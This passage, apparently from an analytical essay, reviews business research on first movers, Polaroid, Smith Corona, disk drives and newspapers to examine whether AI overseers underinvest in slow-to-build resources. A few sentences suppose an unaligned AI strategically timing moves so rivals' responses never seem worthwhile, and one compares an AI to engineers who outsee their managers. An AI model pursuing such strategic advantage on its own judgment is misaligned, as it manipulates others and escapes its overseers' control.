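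But the formula assumes that the firm was already working efficiently, and many firms aren't. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida's *Time Compression (Dis)Economies* (2018) estimated how cost varied with speed in 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. In about 88% of them, the firm could have finished both faster and more cheaply. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. The other 12% showed time compression diseconomies. A latecomer can therefore make up some time by wasting less of it, and the steep part of the table applies only after that. An AI that manages projects well could recover part of the time its overseer lost to hesitation. An efficient rival couldn't speed up this way, but it would also have started earlier and would have less need to.

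### Latecomers that won

Many firms have entered a market late and still come to lead it. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) identified the first firm to sell each of 36 kinds of product, largely from articles and books of the time. Earlier research had relied on surveys of surviving firms, which left out pioneers that had failed and let successful firms misreport their own history. In one widely used database, 52% of firms described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis found that 47% of the true pioneers had failed, that their average market share was 10%, and that they still led in only 11% of the categories. The firms that led each market during its early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8% of them had failed. Chux sold disposable diapers 11 years before Pampers, and Star sold safety razors 27 years before Gillette.

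Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) explains how followers catch up. Pioneers pay to educate customers and to find out which designs don't work, and followers benefit from both for free. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and that they duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. The average time before a major new product faced its first competitor also fell, from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

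Starting early can even be a mistake. Lieberman and Montgomery describe research on the machines that print circuits onto computer chips. Firms that were early with a new generation of these machines did badly if other companies didn't yet have the necessary masks and light-sensitive coatings ready. An AI that persuaded its overseer to build such a machine as soon as possible would have picked a valuable technology but started too early.

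These results weaken premise 3, that an AI that misses a resource early cannot easily make up the loss later, but less than they seem to. The early leaders in Golder and Tellis make late entry look better than it is, because the group includes only firms that were already winning and leaves out late entrants that never led. The successful latecomers also entered with stocks that they had been building for a long time. Coca-Cola launched Diet Coke thirty years after the first diet cola, but it had spent nearly a century building a brand. IBM was six years late to personal computers but had dominated larger ones since the 1950s. Canon took on Xerox in photocopiers without building a matching network of repair staff. According to Dierickx and Cool, it drew on its research to design machines that needed less service, and Xerox's network lost much of its value.

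This suggests that an overseer doesn't have to foresee each product. They do have to build up broad stocks of research skill, reputation and customer relationships before they know what they will use them for. These resources are close to what Christiano meant by flexible influence, and spending on them is the hardest kind to justify in a one-page proposal.

Early success can also make later success more likely. Lieberman and Montgomery report that pioneers in one large sample were more profitable than followers for their first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. For a firm that wants steady dividends, the early advantage and later disadvantage may roughly cancel out, but for a competitor that reinvests, the early profits count for more. Samsung earned high profits at the start of each generation of memory chips, when it had few competitors, and used them to be first with the next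 generation. Many pioneers in the business studies lost because they grew complacent or were reluctant to undercut their own products, and an unaligned AI might have neither weakness.

The length of the head start matters as well. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, studied 34 kinds of everyday consumer goods and found that the pioneer gained a larger market share advantage when the second firm took longer to arrive. Second entrants eventually caught up, but only after more than two decades. Some of the apparent benefit of being early may come from the pioneers' ability. Cirik and Makadok (2023), in *First-Mover Advantages Versus First-Mover Benefits*, point out that firms that move first differ from those that don't, so the record of first movers mixes the effect of timing with the effect of those differences.

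Lieberman and Montgomery argue that being first is an advantage only when the pioneer can keep its technology to itself, can take something scarce such as a location, has customers who would find it costly to switch, or sells a product that becomes more useful as more people use it. They count a place in customers' minds as scarce too, and think it may be the most important kind of scarce resource. Wei Dai's examples of overlooked resources were strategic locations, reputations and slow technologies. A slow technology gives its owner a long lead even if rivals begin copying it immediately. So Wei Dai's objection concerns the cases in which business history is least reassuring, and examples such as diapers and light beer are a poor guide to them.

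### Which lead times AI has shortened

AI has already changed these calculations for software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but says the team would never have spent a year on it. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed.

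This affects the need for foresight as well as the cost. Sumner chose Bun's original language in 2021, and writes that until very recently such a choice was "a one-way decision". In 2026 the team could reverse the choice in under two weeks, so it mattered much less that nobody had foreseen the problems five years earlier.

The port was quick partly because Bun already had stocks that had taken years to build. Claude had a working program to translate and a test suite that made more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. A competitor with the same AI but without the program or the tests would have taken much longer. This is another example of interconnectedness, which AI makes more important because the party that already has good tests and data gets the most out of fast programmers.

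The *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* lists three things that determine how far a firm can speed up accumulation: productivity (how much each unit of effort adds), cycle time (how long one round of the process takes) and limits on absorption (how much the firm can take in at once). In software, AI has greatly increased productivity, and a round of writing and testing can take minutes. Elsewhere, a round may involve pouring a foundation and letting it set, or selling a machine and seeing whether it still works five years later. An AI can plan such rounds better without making each one much shorter.

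Some physical lead times have lengthened. Global Energy Monitor (2026) reports that a new oil or gas field now takes about fifteen years to come online, roughly three times as long as between 1960 and 1980. It attributes the delay partly to more difficult geology, stricter regulation and a lack of infrastructure. Power stations and chip factories are also large construction projects that depend on permits, specialized equipment and grid connections, which faster programming does not provide. AI may still help by finding the kind of waste that Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found in oil and gas. Even so, a developer who needs more electricity in 2030 has to request it before 2029.

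Trust is even harder to build quickly. According to Dierickx and Cool, customers' trust comes from a history of honest dealings. An AI can answer customers faster and make fewer mistakes, but it still needs ten years to build a ten-year record of honesty. The same is true of an overseer who wants allies, regulators or the public to trust their AI.

When AI shortens some lead times and not others, the resources that still take a long time to obtain become more important. If every competitor can produce a program in two weeks, no one stays ahead for long with the program alone, and the advantage moves to whoever has the electricity, the sites and the customers' trust. A short lead can still last if early gains help produce further gains. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence would be temporary and when it would reinforce itself,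 and suggests that this technology may differ from earlier ones in ways that let a leader stay ahead. In that case, a two-week delay could put a competitor at a lasting disadvantage even in software.

The lead time determines how far ahead an overseer needs to see. If copying a rival's program takes eleven days, the overseer can wait until the program is working, look at what it does, and then tell the AI to go ahead. But an overseer deciding whether to develop an oil field has to judge what the oil will be worth in fifteen years.

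## Firms that misjudged what their capabilities were worth

The leaders of Polaroid, which made instant cameras, and Smith Corona, which made typewriters, had to make judgments of this kind, and their decisions are well documented. Both companies led their markets for decades and had money to spend on new technology, yet both went bankrupt. Their leaders were patient, but they had fixed ideas about what their companies' abilities were good for and used those ideas to decide which abilities to build next.

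### Polaroid's digital camera

Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied Polaroid's response to digital photography in depth to learn how managers' understanding of the world affects the capabilities a company accumulates. Their paper came out a year before Polaroid went bankrupt, so its collapse was not why they chose it, although its digital products were already doing badly.

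In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti says Polaroid's managers believed that a technological breakthrough creates its own market and that all the money in photography comes from film, paper and chemicals. Polaroid therefore sold its cameras at cost or below and made its profit on the film, much as razor companies make theirs on blades.

Both beliefs had a long record of success. *Polaroid*, a lecture given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Davies, 2009), reports that the company's sales grew 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Polaroid spent eight and a half years and $500 million developing the SX-70, an instant camera launched in 1972. When Kodak began selling instant cameras in 1976, Polaroid used its patents to force Kodak out of the market and eventually collected $925 million in damages.

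Polaroid's belief in technology led it to take up digital imaging early. It set up an electronic imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Digital imaging took more than 40% of the research budget by 1989 and about two-thirds by 1996. The imaging group's first big project was a digital version of the classic Polaroid camera, which would have printed its own pictures, so customers would have kept buying paper. The technology of the 1980s wasn't good enough for that, so the engineers turned to an ordinary digital camera, which needs neither film nor paper.

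They soon had one. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*, a page from an online camera museum, dates a prototype to 1992, while Gavetti dates a working prototype for the consumer market to 1993 and calls it arguably the first of its kind. Polaroid announced the camera only in March 1996, when more than forty other firms were already selling digital cameras. The museum attributes the delay to management and "several other reasons". In Gavetti's account, the engineers thought digital cameras were the future of photography and did not mind that they broke the company's business model, but senior managers objected and had the authority to decide. They moved the group to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped.

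The managers were more patient with products that fitted their beliefs. Polaroid showed a printer for medical images, called Helios, to radiologists in 1989 and began shipping a large-format version in late 1995. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the digital imaging division, which included the medical business, lost $190 million in one year around that time. A hospital that buys a printer has to keep buying something to print on, so Helios, unlike the camera, could earn money the way Polaroid's managers expected.

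Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Polaroid earns $200 from film over the life of an instant camera, but only $30 from selling a digital camera. Each digital camera it sells leaves it $170 worse off if the customer would otherwise have kept buying film, and $30 better off if the customer would otherwise have bought another company's digital camera. Managers can do this arithmetic perfectly and still make the wrong choice if they misjudge whether people will still want film. Polaroid's engineers expected people to stop wanting it.

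Polaroid misjudged the camera even though it had money for research, was willing to take on long projects, and had just spent a decade building up knowledge of sensors and electronics. But research alone doesn't make a company good at selling electronic products. Davies describes Polaroid as successful at developing the technologies but not at commercializing them, and as late as 1997 more than 90% of its revenue came from established products. In Dierickx and Cool's terms, managers kept up the flow of investment into technical knowledge for fifteen years but put very little into the ability to sell electronic products.

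It is less clear that the managers were wrong about cameras. They were still making the same argument in 2001, when Polaroid's chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, told analysts and reporters that there was "very little profit in selling cameras" and that the profit in digital imaging would come from consumables. InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*, which covered the event, also reported that Polaroid had become second only to Sony in sales of digital cameras. The company went bankrupt later that year despite those sales, so DiCamillo may have been right about how little the cameras earned.

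The weaker part of the argument was that consumables would earn as much in a digital world as they had before. DiCamillo pointed out that people had bought more than 11 million digital cameras the previous year, yet only 2% of the pictures printed that year were digital. Polaroid thought this was because printing was too complicated and expensive, and it had developed two new printing technologies to fix that. But the same figures could also mean that people with digital cameras were happy to look at their pictures on a screen. Someone who already believes the money is in prints will think of the first explanation much more easily.

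An earlier launch might not have helped much either. The 1996 camera cost between $2,995 and $4,995, and most buyers were photography studios. According to the museum, 60 megabytes of memory accounted for about $2,000 of the price of the most expensive model. The parts would presumably have cost more in 1992. Polaroid could have used four more years on the market to practice designing, making and selling electronics, but nobody can say what that practice would have been worth.

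People inside Polaroid saw that digital cameras would matter in time to build one of the first, but the people who could have put it on sale did not. This makes Polaroid one of several firms that noticed a change and failed to fund a response. Better forecasts wouldn't have been enough, since the company already employed the people who made them. Senior managers had to recognize which subordinates to believe, and that was harder than it looks now, because the same engineers had earlier been too optimistic about a camera that printed its own pictures.

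### How Smith Corona overrated its name

Like Polaroid's managers, Smith Corona's undervalued a new capability, but they also overvalued an old one. In 1980 the company had about half of the US typewriter market, shipped more than a million machines a year and employed over 4,000 people, but it closed in 2001.

Danneels (2010), in *Trying to Become a Different Type of Company*, reconstructed those two decades. Danneels found contact details for 21 former leaders who were in good health and interviewed 17 of them, including chief executives, vice presidents and board members. Danneels also built a timeline of 87 events from about 3,000 pages of press articles, 1,000 pages of securities filings and 3,000 pages of industry data, and bought about 20 old products and 50 advertisements on eBay. People looking back over twenty years may forget events or remember them as neater than they were, so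 Danneels checked the interviews against one another and against what the company had said at the time. The delay also helped, because speaking candidly could no longer harm anyone's career.

Smith Corona had already made one difficult change successfully. In 1976 it opened an electronics laboratory in Connecticut, far from its factory in New York, and hired electrical engineers. It spent $25 million on its first electronic typewriter, which came out in 1980. An electronic typewriter had about 400 parts, compared with 3,300 in an electric one, so the company had to redesign almost everything, including its manufacturing process. It had operating losses of $114.6 million between 1981 and 1985. Sales of electronic typewriters then grew quickly, and by 1988 the company's operating profit was 19.5% of its sales.

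That ten-year wait for a payoff resembles the one in the opening example of the decisive technology. But in 1982, with losses mounting, Smith Corona closed the Connecticut laboratory and moved its engineers next to the factory. From then on, they worked on making typewriters and word processors cheaper and adding features. Danneels calls the ability to build new abilities a "second-order competence", and the laboratory was the closest thing Smith Corona had to one. The company gave it up four years before the laboratory's product succeeded. Such an ability is hard to defend in a bad year because it has no sales of its own.

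Danneels' main contribution is the idea of resource cognition, which means identifying a company's resources and understanding what else the company could use them for. Danneels calls the resulting mental model a resource schema. Economists call a resource fungible if its owner can put it to many uses. Cash is very fungible, while a machine that makes only typewriter keys is not. It is usually obvious how fungible a machine is, but harder to tell with a reputation, which might help sell a dozen other products or none. Managers act on their beliefs about what a resource can do, which may be wrong.

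The table compares what Smith Corona's managers thought of four resources with what Danneels found.

| Resource | What managers thought | What Danneels found |
|---|---|---|
| The brand | It could sell almost any office product. | Customers connected it with typewriters and little else. |
| The network of small dealers | It was a key asset until about 1990. | Large chains were driving the dealers out of business. |
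| Knowledge of customers | They understood home and small-office users well. | They understood how typewriters served those users, but not what else the users might want. |
| Skill in assembling mechanical and electronic parts | They never considered using it for other products. | It might have been valuable elsewhere, but they sold the factories. |

The mistake about the brand cost the company the most. As typewriter sales fell, it put its name on products that other firms made. It started in 1989 with handheld dictionaries and spell checkers, most of which it wrote off or gave away, and later added personal computers, printers, fax machines, laminators, calculators, desk lamps and office chairs. In 1995, products other than typewriters, word processors and their supplies brought in $11.8 million, or 6% of the company's $196.3 million in sales.

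The reasoning behind this was plausible. Typewriters, fax machines and printers all put words on paper, and the same people in small offices might use all three. In focus groups, customers repeatedly said how fond they were of the typewriter that had put them through college. One finance chief wondered why people would pay thousands of dollars for a computer made by "some guy named Dell" when they could buy from a brand they trusted.

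Danneels explains the failure with research on how people remember brands. A brand can call to mind a kind of product (typewriters), a benefit (easy to use) or a situation (working at home). Whichever comes to mind most easily tends to crowd out the others. After a hundred years, the name Smith Corona made people think of typewriters. That association helped when the company moved from electric typewriters to electronic ones and then to word processors, which customers saw as better typewriters. It did not help with computers, and Danneels argues that it hurt the company there.

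The computers were the clearest test. In 1990 Smith Corona formed an alliance with Acer, a Taiwanese manufacturer that wanted to enter the US market. Acer built the machines, and Smith Corona supplied its name, its access to shops and some software. Reviewers found the computers about as good as similarly priced competitors and praised them as easy to use, but hardly anyone bought them. Smith Corona gave up in June 1992, nine months after the launch, and Acer released its next models under its own name.

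Other companies came to the same conclusion about the brand. A large European computer maker needed a well-known name in the United States, and Smith Corona offered its own in exchange for technology. The European firm thought Smith Corona had little to offer except money. Later, Smith Corona's board tried to sell the whole company, but the bidders were mainly interested in the ribbons and correction tapes that owners of old typewriters still needed. One director with a background in mergers and acquisitions remembered being disappointed that nobody would pay for the name.

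In this case a market price would have been a better guide than the managers' judgment. The mine shaft in the earlier example was worth more than its price because nobody had thought of the battery. Smith Corona's managers had thought of many new uses for their brand and offered it to companies that could have tried them, but none accepted. Those refusals were useful evidence only to people prepared to believe them. Smith Corona came out of its first bankruptcy in 1997 with a $10 million advertising campaign to turn its name into a general brand for home offices. One director left because the plan looked the same as the old one, and the company never made an operating profit again.

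### Why the mistakes lasted

Smith Corona's managers overrated their brand and underrated the personal computer. In the 1980s their word processors cost $499 or $599, and computers cost about three times as much. The chief executive thought computers were too expensive and bulky for students and small businesses and belonged to a different market. This was a fair description of computers at the time, but it left out how quickly they were getting cheaper and easier to use. From about 1990, new Windows software removed much of word processors' advantage in simplicity.

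The managers could have taken a warning from the company's own survey of home users, which found that only 10% used their computers solely for word processing. A word processor could therefore have replaced the computer for only about one owner in ten. The managers often pointed out instead that about 80% of people with computers used them for word processing, which seemed to show that most of these people could have bought a cheaper machine. The company published the survey in 1990 as evidence that its word processors could meet most people's needs. Years later, Danneels went through the figures with the former head of marketing, and they agreed that the other 90% had wanted something more.

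These beliefs were recorded at the time, so Danneels did not have to rely on anyone's memory. In late 1992, when the company's sales had already fallen by more than a quarter from their 1989 peak, the chief executive said in print that the market for typewriters and word processors would stay strong.

Investors had made a similar mistake, though they corrected it sooner. Smith Corona went public in July 1989 at $21 a share, which valued the company at about $635 million. News of falling demand followed, and a year later the shares were worth about $5. Many people with money at stake had therefore shared the managers' confidence until 1989, but after that anyone could see from the share price that outsiders had lost it.

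A decade of failed products did not change the managers' minds. One reason Danneels gives is that it is hard to tell why a product has failed. Smith Corona had been accusing Japanese competitors of selling typewriters at unfairly low prices since 1974, in a legal battle that lasted twenty years, so managers always had someone else to blame. They did change their minds about the small dealers, because that loss was much easier to interpret. The number of office superstores rose from 19 in 1988 to 800 in 1993, managers could see the old shops closing, and they stopped describing the dealers as a key asset.

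The other explanation is that nobody could argue with the chief executive. One director remembered saying that computers were the future and the chief executive yelling in reply. Other senior people may have had doubts but did not voice them to this director. As at Polaroid, someone had the right idea, but this time there was no working prototype or group of engineers to support it.

The company had reduced its debts, so money was not the obstacle. Directors recalled that management never asked the largest shareholder to fund anything new, and it didn't ask because nobody had a plan. A former chief operating officer said that, even looking back fifteen years, it was hard to know what the company should have researched.

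This makes it doubtful whether Smith Corona is a case of under-acquisition. Danneels thinks investors would have been wrong to put more money into transforming the company, because its remaining resources would have added nothing. They would have done better to back a new firm such as Dell, or one such as Lexmark that started with a broader brand. If he is right, the managers' error was to keep spending on the brand, and the best decision might have been to wind down the typewriter business and return the money to shareholders.

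### What one company's history can't settle

A good case study can follow a mistake from one decision to the next. Danneels could show that Smith Corona had funds available, that someone raised the right objection and that the chief executive dismissed it. Statistics on a thousand companies would probably miss all of that. But a single case has nothing to compare it with, so we don't know what would have happened if Polaroid had launched its camera in 1992. Danneels says that studying one firm cannot establish how a company's ability to renew itself affects its success.

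People can also draw opposite lessons from the same events about how much power to give technical experts. In Gavetti's version, Polaroid's engineers were right and its managers should have listened. According to the Cambridge Judge Business School, Kamal Munir thinks that with hindsight Polaroid would have restrained its creativity. He advises that "some technical decisions are too important to leave to engineers", because a small technical choice can have large effects on suppliers, production and even financial markets. Polaroid made only one attempt at the transition, so we can't tell from its history which lesson is right.

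*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) finds little evidence of inertia at Kodak, the standard example of a photography company that failed because it would not change. The paper draws on internal reports, speeches, organization charts and the employee newspaper from the fifty years before the company's bankruptcy. According to these documents, Kodak spent heavily on research, developed several digital products, and had separate business units for digital technology from the 1980s onward. If Kodak did most of what the textbooks recommend and still went bankrupt, bankruptcy is weak evidence that a company's leaders misjudged their resources. Authors who start from a famous failure already know how it ended, which makes them especially likely to find a misjudgment.

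### Attention across many firms

A better test would compare many companies that faced the same new technology and moved at different speeds. Fiber optics, which carries signals as light instead of electricity, provided such a test because makers of communications equipment had to decide whether and when to enter an unfamiliar business.

Eggers and Kaplan's *Cognition and Renewal* (2009) followed communications technology firms over time and tested whether the focus of chief executives' attention predicted when their firms entered the fiber-optics market. Studies of attention usually infer it from what executives wrote at the time, for example by counting how often their letters to shareholders mention a subject. The letters were written before anyone knew the result, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

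Eggers and Kaplan used a hazard rate model, which estimates the chance that a firm not yet in a market will enter it in the next period, and how that chance changes with facts about the firm. If firms have a 10% chance of entering each year, they will take ten years on average. If some difference between firms doubles the chance to 20%, the average wait falls to five years.

They found that firms entered sooner when their chief executives paid more attention to the new technology and to the industry it affected, and later when their chief executives concentrated on existing technologies. An executive's attention to the new technology may also have strengthened the effect of the firm's own orientation toward the industry.

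A chief executive's attention to a new technology might simply reflect the firm's capabilities or incentives. A firm with good optical engineers, or with little to lose from the new technology, has reason to enter early, and its chief executive has reason to talk about it. Kaplan (2008), in *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, examined these explanations together, using data on 71 communications firms and their later investment in optical technologies. The chief executive's thinking, the firm's capabilities and its incentives each mattered separately, so leaders' thinking in these firms was not just a reflection of the other two. This helps in interpreting Polaroid, where the three are hard to separate because the managers who believed in film also ran a company that knew how to make it and earned most of its money from it.

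The direction of causation is still uncertain. A chief executive who has already decided to enter a market may start writing about it a year before the first product appears, in which case the decision led to the letters. Entering early can also be a mistake. Demand for fiber-optic equipment collapsed in 2001, and an enthusiastic executive could have led a firm into the market shortly before then and lost a great deal of money. The studies are evidence that leaders' attention affects when a firm acts, but not that firms usually act too late.

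These cases only partly support premise 2, which says that overseers undervalue resources that take years to pay off. Polaroid waited eight and a half years for the SX-70, and Smith Corona waited ten for its electronics to succeed, so neither company was generally unwilling to wait. Their managers undervalued resources that would pay off in an unfamiliar way, such as a camera that used no film, and overvalued those that resembled past successes. An overseer with the same habit might approve a slow project in a familiar field and reject a quick one in a new field. A rule requiring the AI to give more weight to the distant future would then correct for the wrong bias.

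In these histories, senior managers correspond to the overseer, and Polaroid's engineers to an AI that foresees more than its overseer does. The comparison makes the AI's situation look better than it is, because the engineers valued their camera more than their superiors did and had enough freedom to build it, though they could not put it on sale. An AI that valued the camera no more than its overseer did might never have made the prototype. At Smith Corona, such an AI would have worked hard to sell fax machines and office chairs under a typewriter maker's name.

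## Firms that saw the change but did not act in time

A newspaper publisher in the 1990s could fail on the internet in three ways. One publisher doesn't believe that people will read news on a screen. Another believes it but buys a color printing press instead of building a website, because advertisers want color. A third pays for a website but has the print staff run it, and they update it once a day with the morning paper's stories. All three may lose their readers, but a better forecast would have helped only the first.

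The first publisher failed at recognition, the second at funding and the third at use. An AI that predicts well can correct a failure of recognition if its overseer believes it. The other two failures can happen even when the forecast is right and the people in charge accept it. Polaroid's engineers had already run into a similar problem.

### Disk drives that existing customers didn't want

Hard disk drives store a computer's data, and manufacturers kept making them smaller. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. The seventeen firms that made disk drives in 1976 were all fairly large and diversified. By 1995 the industry was producing about $18 billion worth of drives a year, but all of those firms except IBM had failed or sold their drive businesses.

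Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, tried to explain why firms that had looked well managed lost their lead. They found that established firms were the first to develop technologies of every sort, including radical ones, when existing customers needed them. The same firms fell behind on simpler technologies that were at first useful only in new markets, so technical difficulty can't explain why they fell behind.

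Christensen and Bower took their record of innovations from industry magazines and interviewed managers who had played key roles. AcaWiki's summary of the paper gives the usual sequence. Engineers, often at an established firm, build a working prototype of a smaller disk drive. The firm shows it to its existing customers, who aren't interested, so managers put the money into the drives those customers want. New companies, often founded by people who have left the established firm, sell the smaller drive to a niche market and improve it until it can compete in the main market. The established firm then revives its own prototype, often too late.

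A firm can fail to develop the smaller drive in time without anyone rejecting it. Suppose a manager has twenty engineers to assign to either a larger-capacity drive or the small one. A computer maker has promised to buy 100,000 of the larger-capacity drives, and no one has promised to buy any of the small ones. Assigning the engineers to the small drive would lose the firm a big order this year, while any harm from assigning them to the larger-capacity drive would appear years later, perhaps under a different manager. Each such choice is easy to defend, but after enough of them the firm has no small drive to sell.

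Some managers may also have failed to recognize the value of small drives, because they believed their customers and concluded that the drives had no future. The customers had answered honestly about what they wanted for their current computers, but the firm needed to know what other people would want for computers that hardly anyone was making yet. Even so, Christensen and Bower's account implies that a correct forecast would often not have been enough, because the project would still have had no customer and would have been competing for engineers with projects that had several.

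The newcomers did less well than the story suggests. Of the 129 firms that entered the industry between 1976 and 1995, 109 failed. About 16% survived, compared with about 6% of the original firms, though many newcomers had fewer years in which to fail. A manager in 1985 who expected most makers of small drives to go bankrupt could have been right and still have lost the market to the few that succeeded.

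The engineers could resign and take their foresight elsewhere, so it wasn't wasted. An overseer-limited AI can't leave to found a competitor, and few people would want it to have that ability. If its overseer shelves the prototype, the technology gets built only when another group has the same idea.

### Waiting to protect existing profits

A firm can also have good reasons for moving slowly. Suppose an established firm earns 100 from large drives, and anyone can develop a small drive for 25. Small drives would bring in 60 in total but would reduce the profit on large drives by 40. The table shows the results for the established firm and a newcomer, assuming they split the 60 equally if both sell small drives.

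| Who sells small drives | Established firm's profit | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The established firm only | 100 − 40 + 60 − 25 = 95 | 0 |
| The newcomer only | 100 − 40 = 60 | 60 − 25 = 35 |
| Both | 100 − 40 + 30 − 25 = 65 | 30 − 25 = 5 |

If there is no rival, the established firm loses 5 by launching the small drive, while a newcomer with the same forecast and costs gains 35. If launching first would keep newcomers out, the established firm should launch at once, because it would end up with 95 instead of 60. If newcomers will come anyway, launching only raises its outcome from 60 to 65. Its managers can therefore know exactly what small drives will be worth and still make the wrong decision because they misjudge what rivals will do.

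A firm's new product can take sales from its old ones, which economists call cannibalization. Firms may also move early to keep rivals out, which is called preemption. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) measured both among disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998, and whether innovation cost established firms more or less than newcomers. Igami estimated how readily buyers would replace one size of drive with another and what the drives cost to make, then used these estimates to calculate how much profit each firm stood to make. Igami then inferred how large the cost of innovating must have been to explain the firms' actual decisions, and simulated the industry with firms ignoring one of these incentives at a time.

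Cannibalization explained at least 51% of established firms' delay in innovating relative to newcomers. The established firms held back even though they had strong reasons to preempt their rivals and could innovate much more cheaply than newcomers. Igami suggests that much of what other researchers had attributed to organizational inertia may be firms protecting their existing sales. The model assumes that firms look ahead and have rational expectations about how the industry will develop, so it is better at showing that the delay could have been sensible than at showing what managers were thinking.

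Rivals can exploit a firm's sensible decision to wait. *Disruptive Timing*, a paper in Management Science, models a newcomer that chooses when to enter a market and an established firm that chooses whether and when to switch technologies. Both the technology and the firms' skills improve over time. By timing its entry well, whether early or late, the newcomer can delay or prevent the established firm's response. An unaligned AI that knew where its competitors' income came from could time its moves in the same way, so that responding always looked slightly less worthwhile to them than carrying on.

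### How often the theory fits

Christensen developed the disk drive argument into a general theory of disruptive innovation, which he set out in two books, the second written with Michael Raynor. In the theory, established firms keep improving their products until they offer more than most customers can use, which leaves room for simpler and cheaper products. The established firms could respond but fail to, and so they flounder.

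*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, interviewed or surveyed at least one expert on each of 77 cases from the two books. The experts were promised anonymity, and disruption wasn't mentioned until the end of the conversation. They often disagreed with the theory.

| What the theory expects | Cases where the experts doubted it |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
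| The products came to exceed customers' needs | 60 (78%) |
| The firms were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| The firms floundered because of the new competitor | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements. The cases were examples picked by the theory's own authors, so a random sample of industries would probably fit the theory less well.

The low figure of 9% comes largely from the claim that products exceed customers' needs, which hardly matters for an overseer. The question here is how often firms could have responded and suffered because they didn't. The experts accepted that firms were able to respond in 47 cases and that they floundered in 48. Since there were only 77 cases, at least 18 (23%) must be in both groups, and as many as 47 could be. Failures to act in time are therefore real and may be common among these examples, but we can't tell from the study how common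 they are in business generally. The overlap also doesn't prove that responding would have been worthwhile.

Many of the other firms had no good option. Christensen and Raynor had suggested that national post offices could have offered email, but an expert pointed out that their managers had very little control over prices or working practices. An airline that wanted to copy its low-cost rivals would have needed different aircraft, workers, airports and gates. A professor who studies digital electronics thought Sony should have prepared to leave the television display market instead of losing money defending its position. Fujifilm, often praised for moving into digital cameras faster than Kodak, barely covers its operating costs on cameras. It prospered by using its knowledge of chemicals and information technology in other products, such as coatings and cosmetics.

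Belief in disruption has also produced bad forecasts. Christensen and Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch drives were ignoring 1.8-inch drives, as earlier firms had ignored new formats. When Gary Marks, a vice president at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in public, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Marks was right, and manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives. An overseer who had learned from the history of disk drives to distrust reluctant managers would have invested in the wrong size.

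Christensen responded to the lack of statistical support by arguing that statistical measures are too blunt and that close study of cases bears the theory out. Christensen (2018), writing with several colleagues, maintained that people still widely misunderstood the theory's core concepts. His first argument is weaker now that experts have reviewed the cases and found many exceptions. Still, many of these experts gave examples of managers who had overlooked or misread a threat, though they doubted that this usually happens. One, who directs research on corporate strategy, thought that managers make the right choice on average.

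### Newspapers that paid for the web and ran it like print

Spending money isn't always enough either. Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard, followed eight newspaper organizations as they responded to digital publishing. In results published in 2005, Gilbert distinguished two kinds of inertia, resource rigidity and routine rigidity. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of later research, defines resource rigidity as a failure to change what an organization invests in. Routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use those investments. The publisher with the color press showed resource rigidity, and the publisher with the once-a-day website showed routine rigidity.

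Gilbert found that newspapers released money for digital publishing when managers saw it as a threat. In Gilbert's account, this perception was both necessary and sufficient to overcome resource rigidity, but it made routine rigidity worse. Managers who felt threatened let fewer people make decisions, experimented less and relied more on what the newspaper already had. So a newspaper could spend heavily on a website and get something close to an electronic copy of the print edition.

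Newspapers did better when they set up the digital business as a separate unit. Managers of the parent company could keep seeing the internet as a threat, and so keep funding the unit, while the people in the unit could treat it as an opportunity and try things that a print newspaper would not. People from outside the newspaper business helped bring about the separation, because those who had spent their careers in print tended to assume that the website belonged in the newsroom. Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, studied a single newspaper organization in more detail and again found that the two views could coexist in one firm.

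König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, repeated the study with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies. They first tried to apply Gilbert's findings but found important anomalies that a single scale from threat to opportunity couldn't explain. They replaced the scale with two questions: whether managers expected to gain or lose from the change, and how much control they thought they had over it.

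ESCP reports that managers who expected a loss released money only when they felt moderately in control, perhaps because those who feel helpless see no point in spending and those who feel fully in control see no hurry. Contrary to Gilbert, managers who expected a substantial gain also released money, as long as they felt in control, so fear of a loss isn't necessary. The later study did support separate units. In these companies, a separate unit developed its own identity and a sense of freedom, which made its members feel more in control, expect gains and experiment more.

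FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of Gilbert's study and classifies its outcome as mixed. Both studies followed a small number of companies closely over time, and neither can rule out that the firms which set up separate units were already more willing to change.

### An overseer who believes the forecast but answers to others

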